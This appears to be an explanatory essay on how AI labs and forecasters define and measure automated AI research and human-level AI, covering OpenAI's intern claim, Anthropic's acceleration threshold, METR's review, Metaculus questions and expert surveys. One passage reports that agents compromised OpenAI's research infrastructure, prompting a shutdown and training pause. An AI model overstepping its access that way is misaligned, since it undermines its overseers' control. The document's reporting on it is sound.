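In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported progress towards automating one job, their own staff's AI research. A system that could do the whole job could design and train its own successor, achieving full recursive self-improvement. No system had reached that point by June, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. When OpenAI published its figures in September, Willison (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement seemed to be the company's "new AGI".

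Automated research is easier to observe than AGI. A company can find out whether AI can do AI research by looking at its own code, experiments and computing bills, and by asking its own researchers. It would have to study hospitals, law firms and building sites to learn whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A company can also set dates for automated research, as Altman and Pachocki did in October 2025 when they announced targets of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and the autonomous researcher by March 2028.

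Progress in automating AI research also affects when AI will be able to do other jobs. If AI doubled the pace of AI research, a model that was four years away might arrive in two, whereas an AI that learns to keep accounts is no closer to designing bridges. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to automate research first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the company's core business plan. He says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

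Automated research is still a substitute milestone for human-level general intelligence, because a system might train excellent models but be very bad at other work, such as negotiating a lease. Research can also speed up considerably while people make all the important decisions, so faster research doesn't show that AI has reached human level at anything.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. It defined an intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

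Under this definition, someone else has to define the task, and "human direction" could mean one instruction at the start or a correction every ten minutes. OpenAI also didn't specify how often the system has to succeed. A system that finished one three-day task in ten could in some sense carry out such tasks, but few laboratories would keep a human intern who succeeded that rarely. The technology site Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI's post mentions no outside check.

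OpenAI has also changed its description of the second target. In 2025 Altman and Pachocki wanted a fully autonomous researcher, while the September post describes one "that can work under human supervision". The two descriptions are compatible, since a system that can work alone can also work under supervision, but the newer one would let OpenAI declare success earlier. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) interprets the target as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

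OpenAI published several internal figures alongside its claim. Most measure how much researchers use AI, and only the last two in the table directly concern how well AI does their work.

| Published figure | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Use | Counts running time, whatever the result |
| More than $7,000 of AI use a day by a researcher at the 90th percentile | Use | Counts spending |
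| Record number of experiments per active experimenter | Research activity | Available computing grew too |
| High-level planning a minimal share of agents' output | Type of use | Plans are short |
| Higher success rates at several task lengths, January to July | Ability | An AI system judged success |
| At least one human intervention in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Ability with help | Doesn't show how much help |

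OpenAI's first figure measures how long agents ran, though Kahn opens his report by describing it as more than three days of research output for each human day. Four agents running for six hours each count as three agent-workdays, even if all four were working on the same bug. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) also questions whether each researcher has in effect gained three colleagues. The figure does show how quickly researchers adopted agents, whose total running time was below human working time until June.

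OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcome of each task and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. The success rate excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could change it a lot. If 50 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 30 are unclear, the success rate is 71 per cent without the unclear tasks, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they keep the hardest four-hour tasks for themselves, the agents' success rate will overstate how well agents would do on all four-hour tasks.

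The interventions fit OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction. But the definition mentions tasks of a few days, which would probably need more help than tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of it. Counting output is a crude way to measure planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for the next project takes 5,000 lines. But OpenAI separately wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so the small share is probably not just a result of how the company counted.

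The parts of research that agents don't speed up limit the overall gain, as human checking does on GDPval. If researchers spend 60 per cent of their time on work that agents make ten times faster, a project that took 100 days takes 40 + 6 = 46 days, so research is about 2.2 times faster. Even if agents did that work instantly, research would be only 2.5 times faster. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks AI is worst at will become the bottlenecks, and that research also depends on the supply of computing power.

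OpenAI probably did meet its own definition. METR's time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra offers some outside support, though the model has only a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks of that length. But the figures don't show that AI could replace a junior researcher, who also has to notice when someone has set the wrong task.

OpenAI attached no contract term or safeguard to the milestone. Safety incidents affected its research that summer more than the milestone did. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

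In the following week, with Astra-class models restricted, the computing allocated to them in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. It follows that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

OpenAI's leaders were also uneasy about the pace they were reporting. According to Kahn, Pachocki published an essay on the day of the intern announcement saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

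### "Powerful AI" and Claude's share of the research

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already chosen a different term from AGI, which he considered imprecise and burdened with science fiction. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote about "powerful AI", which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A powerful AI would have these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
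- It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
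- The copies can work separately or together.

This list specifies several things that "human-level" leaves open, including which people set the standard and how independently and quickly the system works. But it isn't an operational definition, because Amodei didn't say how to compare a system with a Nobel laureate or how many fields count as "most". The number of copies also depends on hardware, so a company with the same model but a hundredth of the chips could run only tens of thousands of copies and would fall short of his description.

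Anthropic's published measurements are narrower, covering Claude's contribution to the company's own research. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's time-horizon study, estimated what such a rise implies for researchers' total output. He assumed that each line of code was as good as before 2025 and no wordier, which is a large assumption because a program can be longer without doing more. In every model he tried under that assumption, coding agents alone more than doubled output. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

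Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to measuring ability. The company took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. The article describes the test as picking a better step than the human, but it describes the score as matching the human's judgement. If the score is how often Claude's step was better, 50 per cent is human level and Claude has passed it. If it is how often the two agreed, Claude still disagreed with the researcher about a third of the time, and the score doesn't show which of them was right.

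In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on Anthropic's own models to rate how much of the work AI had led.

Deciding whether Claude "led" the work also requires a judgement about who was in charge. If a researcher writes a two-line request, Claude plans and runs the experiment, and the researcher then rejects its conclusion and orders a second run, raters might disagree. One might credit Claude because it designed the experiment, while another might credit the researcher, who chose the question and made the final decision. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is too large for a few borderline cases to explain, but the exact percentages are less certain than the increase.

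### Anthropic's research threshold

Unlike OpenAI's intern milestone, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is part of a safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company will use as its models become more capable. The October 2024 version had a single threshold, which a model could reach either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

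In March 2025 Anthropic split these into two thresholds. It defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in one year. It estimated that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had been growing about 35-fold a year. Two years of such growth in one would be a 1,225-fold increase (35²), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

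1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

This threshold measures how much AI speeds up research, whereas the one about entry-level researchers measures whether AI can do their job. AI could double the pace of research without being able to do any researcher's whole job, just as spreadsheets made accountants faster without replacing them. It could also automate the entry-level job without doubling the pace, if progress depended mostly on computing power or the judgement of senior staff.

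Before the July version took effect, METR (2026) had pointed out a related gap in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In a May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. METR also criticized the sample size and question framing of a survey the report relied on, which asked staff how they used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists other evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

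In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

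METR read both versions and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public statement's "less than two". Although 1.97 is less than two, nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to distinguish them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

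### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The August review was part of a larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

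METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The published part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
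|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, and good scores may not carry over to less tidy work.

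METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Whether these estimates meet Anthropic's threshold depends on how one reads the second condition. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the earlier rate. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast. But if AI only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, an overall pace of twice the earlier rate is enough.

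The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a fixed period that began in March 2024, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period as one reason the true acceleration might be smaller. Cotra nevertheless concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. This was her own opinion; she works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

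The assessment didn't find that Anthropic had automated its researchers. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR (2026) had earlier evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 with limited access in September, and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was not certain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of that evaluation before publication.

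### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Let these contribute growth rates of *c* and *m*. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, methods must improve at a rate of 2(*c* + *m*) − *c* = *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times the old rate. Cotra puts this at about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
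2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and progress on methods varies with the square root of their product, then improving methods 2 to 3 times faster with the same computing takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes more work over time. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10 times.

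Her comparison is with a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done in a day as one. They have to coordinate, and some work has to happen in order.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her result. This is weak support, because METR's previous research found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Her result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 and the same assumptions about *c* and *m*, methods would have to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which would take about 2.6 to 3.2 times as much work. Kwa's "more than twofold" would then be nearly enough.

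### What each group could see

Readers outside Anthropic cannot check METR's main conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material.

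The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress on algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research accelerating further over the next year. Readers have to take this finding, one of the most important for predicting what comes next, largely on trust.

Bot Mutiny describes two other limits on the assessment. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. METR disclosed all of this itself, which makes the report more credible, but an evaluator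 that needs a company's permission to enter is less independent than an inspector with a legal right of entry.

| Group | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaders and relevant staff | Internal models, research data and the private risk report | The equivalent data at rival companies |
| METR | Internal data, about fifteen staff and the private risk report | All of Anthropic's internal systems, and its division of computing between capabilities and safety |
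| Investors | The prospectus and everything the public could see | The redacted evidence |
| The public | METR's redacted report, the public risk report and scores of released models | The redacted evidence |

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with access only to the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Newer internal models make that argument hard to sustain, and they helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

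On 2 November, three days before METR's report, Anthropic updated the public filings for its stock market listing to warn that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

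The day before, Anthropic had published a technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements can both be true, because the report's judgment is about a single model and the other statement is about the direction of the company's research. Readers who saw only one statement could still have formed a very different impression from those who saw only the other.

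Anthropic's policy allows it to rely on expected progress. This is reasonable for an early warning, because a company that waited until it had measured a full year of doubled progress would recognize the acceleration a year late. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, particularly when they concern models that nobody outside the company has used. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar weakness when it depended on the ability to earn future profits.

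Anthropic's incentives also differed between the documents. A company has a legal reason to warn investors of risks in a prospectus, and rapid progress may also attract them. Admitting in a safety report that it has crossed a threshold can oblige it to do more. These incentives could help explain why Anthropic placed itself below the threshold in its August risk report and above it in its November filing, but its research also advanced in those three months. METR's report appeared between the two documents as well, although the warning of 2 November came before METR's report.

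METR's work still gave the public more information than it would otherwise have had. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that most details about AI and its risks come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's intern claim had no comparable outside assessment, so readers had only the data the company chose to publish.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee, later wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

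Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. OpenAI has called for a rule requiring AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would have to specify what to measure, because OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays and Anthropic's doubled pace of progress are not comparable.

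## How forecasting questions and surveys define human-level AI

OpenAI could set a date for its automated researcher and leave the exact definition until later, because it would also judge the result. Forecasters who want other people to score them need resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a forecasting question. Without these, a forecaster whose date passes uneventfully can claim to have meant something else by AGI. Two forecasters who give dates 20 years apart may also agree about what AI will be able to do and disagree only about what "AGI" means.

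The investor Nathan Benaich made nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, and the last was "AGI 2027". He grades his own predictions every year. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that Benaich graded two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong, and that when a prediction has several conditions, he grades it on all of them, not just the easiest. But "AGI 2027" is the only one of the nine without a definition, so he could defend almost any grade for it.

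### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two long-running questions about AGI, each with about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Each has four criteria, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduce in full. Metaculus settles each question as a whole, so the verdicts on single criteria in the last column are unofficial.

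| Question | What the system has to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed; the prize no longer runs |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on Winograd questions | Probably met; obsolete |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, using images of the exam pages | Probably met |
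| Weakly general | Learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and sound, in which judges try to expose it | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Average 90% on a question set covering many subjects, with at least 75% in each | Probably met; obsolete |
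| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the coding benchmark APPS at the first attempt | Probably met; obsolete |

A single "unified" system has to meet all four of a question's criteria. For example, it must be able to explain its answer to an exam question or name the objects it sees in the game. This requirement keeps a bundle of four specialized programs from counting as general.

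Winograd questions test common sense through pronouns. In "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", a reader has to work out that "it" means the jug. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd criterion, GPT-4 with the exam and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, leaving only the video game. The summary gives GPT-4's exam result as about 75 per cent accuracy, but the criterion requires scoring higher than 75 per cent of students. The original question also required that the training data include fewer than ten SAT papers. Outsiders can't check this for a commercial model, and a later version of the question dropped the limit.

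The Turing test is harder to settle. GPT-4.5 convinced participants that it was the human 73 per cent of the time, but a commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* pointed out that those conversations lasted five minutes, while that market requires at least two hours. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, is no longer held, so anyone applying its standard has to guess what its judges would have accepted. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* resolved as "Ambiguous". The weakly general question avoided that outcome because it requires only a test of the same type, though this leaves more room for dispute.

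A capable AI could also lose a long Turing test because of its safety training, for example if a judge asked both players to write something that AI companies forbid.

Developers have little reason to attempt some of the remaining criteria, such as playing the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge*, just to settle a question on a forecasting site. Current models may well be able to meet that criterion, since GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, although *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires quick reactions. A credible statement from the developer would be enough to resolve the weakly general question. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses would vote.

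### How the community's forecast has moved

Neither question had resolved by late October 2026, and the harder one was still open in early December. The table gives the community's median forecast at several dates, taken from copies of Metaculus pages and, for March 2026, from Longterm Wiki.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
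| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | | April 2030 |

The forecast for general AI slipped by three years during 2025 and then returned to where it had started. The forecast for weakly general AI kept slipping until the summer of 2026, although AI improved quickly throughout. The most likely reason is that its unmet criteria require someone to run a test, so each month without a demonstration pushes the date back regardless of what the models can do. Small movements are even less informative. For example, within two weeks in October 2025, one forecast moved four months earlier and the other moved two months later.

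In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the middle half of their probability for the arrival of weakly general AI between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The range could start a month in the past because the question resolves to the date when a developer first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judges recognize it later. Forecasters therefore thought there was about a one in four chance that such a system had already been publicly described by 23 September.

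The same page suggests that the odder criteria matter. A third question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive, and the median answer was 28.1 months. Added to September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast for general AI. Only 357 people answered the third question, and medians from different questions don't have to be consistent. But forecasters may have put general AI later because they doubted that anyone would promptly have a robot assemble the model Ferrari, as that question requires.

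### Two survey questions and a gap of 69 years

Surveys of researchers have used definitions that are closer to what people usually mean by human-level AI, but the dates they produce depend heavily on wording. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe two questions about the point at which machines outperform people at everything:

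- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They concern when the technology will be feasible, not when employers will adopt it.

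Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
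| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first question and 774 answered the second. Each person saw only one of the two, so no one contradicted themselves. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an analysis of the gap, notes that the survey assigned the versions at random. The two groups should therefore have had similar views, and the difference in their answers must come from the questions.

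Read strictly, the definitions imply that full automation should come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later. Katja Grace meant "task" to be very general, so that a whole occupation could count as one complicated task. A machine that does every task better than people would therefore also do every job better. The definition of full automation is also slightly weaker, since it requires only that the machines "could be built".

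Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several explanations:

1. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those answering the other may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes.
2. Those asked about full automation had first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious.
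3. "Occupations" may have brought physical work to mind more than "tasks" did.
4. Some may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

The second explanation looks the most plausible. Disruption would have to be very likely, or very long, to add seven decades. And if respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle, they would probably have named trades such as plumbing as the last to be automated. Instead, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, with 91 answers, followed by scientists with 77. Many respondents seem to have thought of jobs like their own, including everything in those jobs that a list of tasks leaves out.

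The forecasts depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three fixed probabilities, and their combined answers put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. The others gave a probability for each of three fixed periods, and their combined answers put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two results. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate.

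The first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016, already showed the gap between HLMI and full automation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the two results side by side. A 2019 survey by another team set a lower bar. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machines collectively had to be able to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but they didn't have to do them more cheaply. A single year quoted from either team as researchers' forecast for "human-level AI" therefore leaves out most of what determined it, including the definition respondents were given.

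The 2023 forecasts are also old. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". One forecast from 2023 now looks especially wrong. Respondents thought AI would take about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. However, the survey's milestone requires a solution "without more input from humans", and people supplied the initial strategies for that proof, so a strict judge could say the milestone is still unmet.

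### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a commercially available system that meets two conditions, set out in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

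1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is more specific about "human-level" than most, because it sets out the people, the year of their performance, the tasks, the share of tasks and the price. The word "every" also makes it demanding. If there were 300 such occupations, and a system had a 99 per cent chance of meeting the standard in each, independently of the others, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of meeting it in all 300. Real occupations overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but a few difficult jobs could still delay the milestone for years.

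The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such a system will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median date was 2047.

Headlines tend to omit the assumption, which changes the number. Treating the experts' median answers as one person's view gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so around 2057.

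A footnote in the institute's summary describes the milestone differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that outperforms 95 of 100 tax advisers would meet the definition in the main text but not the one in the footnote. The full question set the threshold at the 90th percentile, but someone who reads only the footnote would think the panel had forecast something much harder.

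No one could test a system in every non-physical occupation, so the institute relies on its panel's judgement. The experts were forecasting whether more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI, as defined, exists. This makes the question possible to settle, but the forecast then depends on the panellists' opinions as well as on what AI systems can do.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses an earlier survey of the same panel. Panellists forecast how their colleagues' votes would divide, but the results were reported as probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is 95 per cent sure that progress will be slow, but expects only 60 per cent of the panel to describe it that way. She answers 60, and readers conclude that she is much less sure than she is. The 2026 question avoids this confusion because forecasters give the probability of a majority.

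### One system and three verdicts

Suppose a company releases a system in 2027 with these results:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 93 per cent of the tasks, at twice the cost of human labour.
- It passes a two-hour Turing test against determined judges.
- It averages 96 per cent on the many-subject question set, with a lowest score of 81, and solves 94 per cent of the coding problems.
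- It scores above the 95th percentile in SAT mathematics and gets 97 per cent on Winograd questions.
- When it controls a robot arm, it snaps the front suspension of the model Ferrari.
- Nobody has tried it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the company has no interest in the subject.

| Criteria | Deciding fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Meets the standard in every occupation, within the price limit | AGI |
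| Metaculus, general | Can't assemble the car | Not AGI |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Nobody has run the game | Not settled |

The system has reached the milestone that experts expected around 2050, while the question that forecasters expect to resolve first is still open. The verdicts could also change even if the system's intelligence stayed the same. If a chip shortage tripled its running costs, the system would cost six times as much as human labour, which would reverse the first verdict. A better robot hand from another company might reverse the second, and a hobbyist might settle the third in a weekend.

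The system would also fail to meet the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, because it can't do every physical task and costs more than people.

### Criteria that are easy to check and criteria that matter

Anthony and Barnett chose tests that two strangers could check, and in 2020 it was reasonable to think that a system that passed them all would be close to general intelligence. Since then, systems that few people would have called AGI at the time have passed most of the written tests. Precise criteria tend to become outdated this way because developers improve their systems on popular tests, and because an author has to guess years in advance which abilities will arrive together. Adding the model car task made the general question harder, but it also made the forecast depend partly on progress in robotic dexterity.

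The institute's milestone is closer to what an employer or a finance minister wants to know, but it relies on judgement, and a panel voting on a close case might split much as the public would. Benaich's "AGI 2027" takes this trade-off to its extreme, since it covers whatever each reader cares about but can't be scored.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on AGI, have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks that Marcus describes by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide. If AI can do them, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 / 22,000), though Marcus says the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and not his own.

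Allowing two failures keeps one badly chosen task from deciding the result. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each criterion by a given date, independently of the others, it has a 41 per cent chance of meeting all four on a Metaculus list but a 68 per cent chance of doing at least eight of ten tasks. But the two failures might be the ones that matter most, for example if a system could do everything except learn from experience.

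### Forecasting several narrower milestones

Forecasters could instead ask about several narrow substitutes for AGI, each with a published result. The institute's panel also did this, using METR's time horizon. In April 2026, the longest 80 per cent time horizon of any model was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

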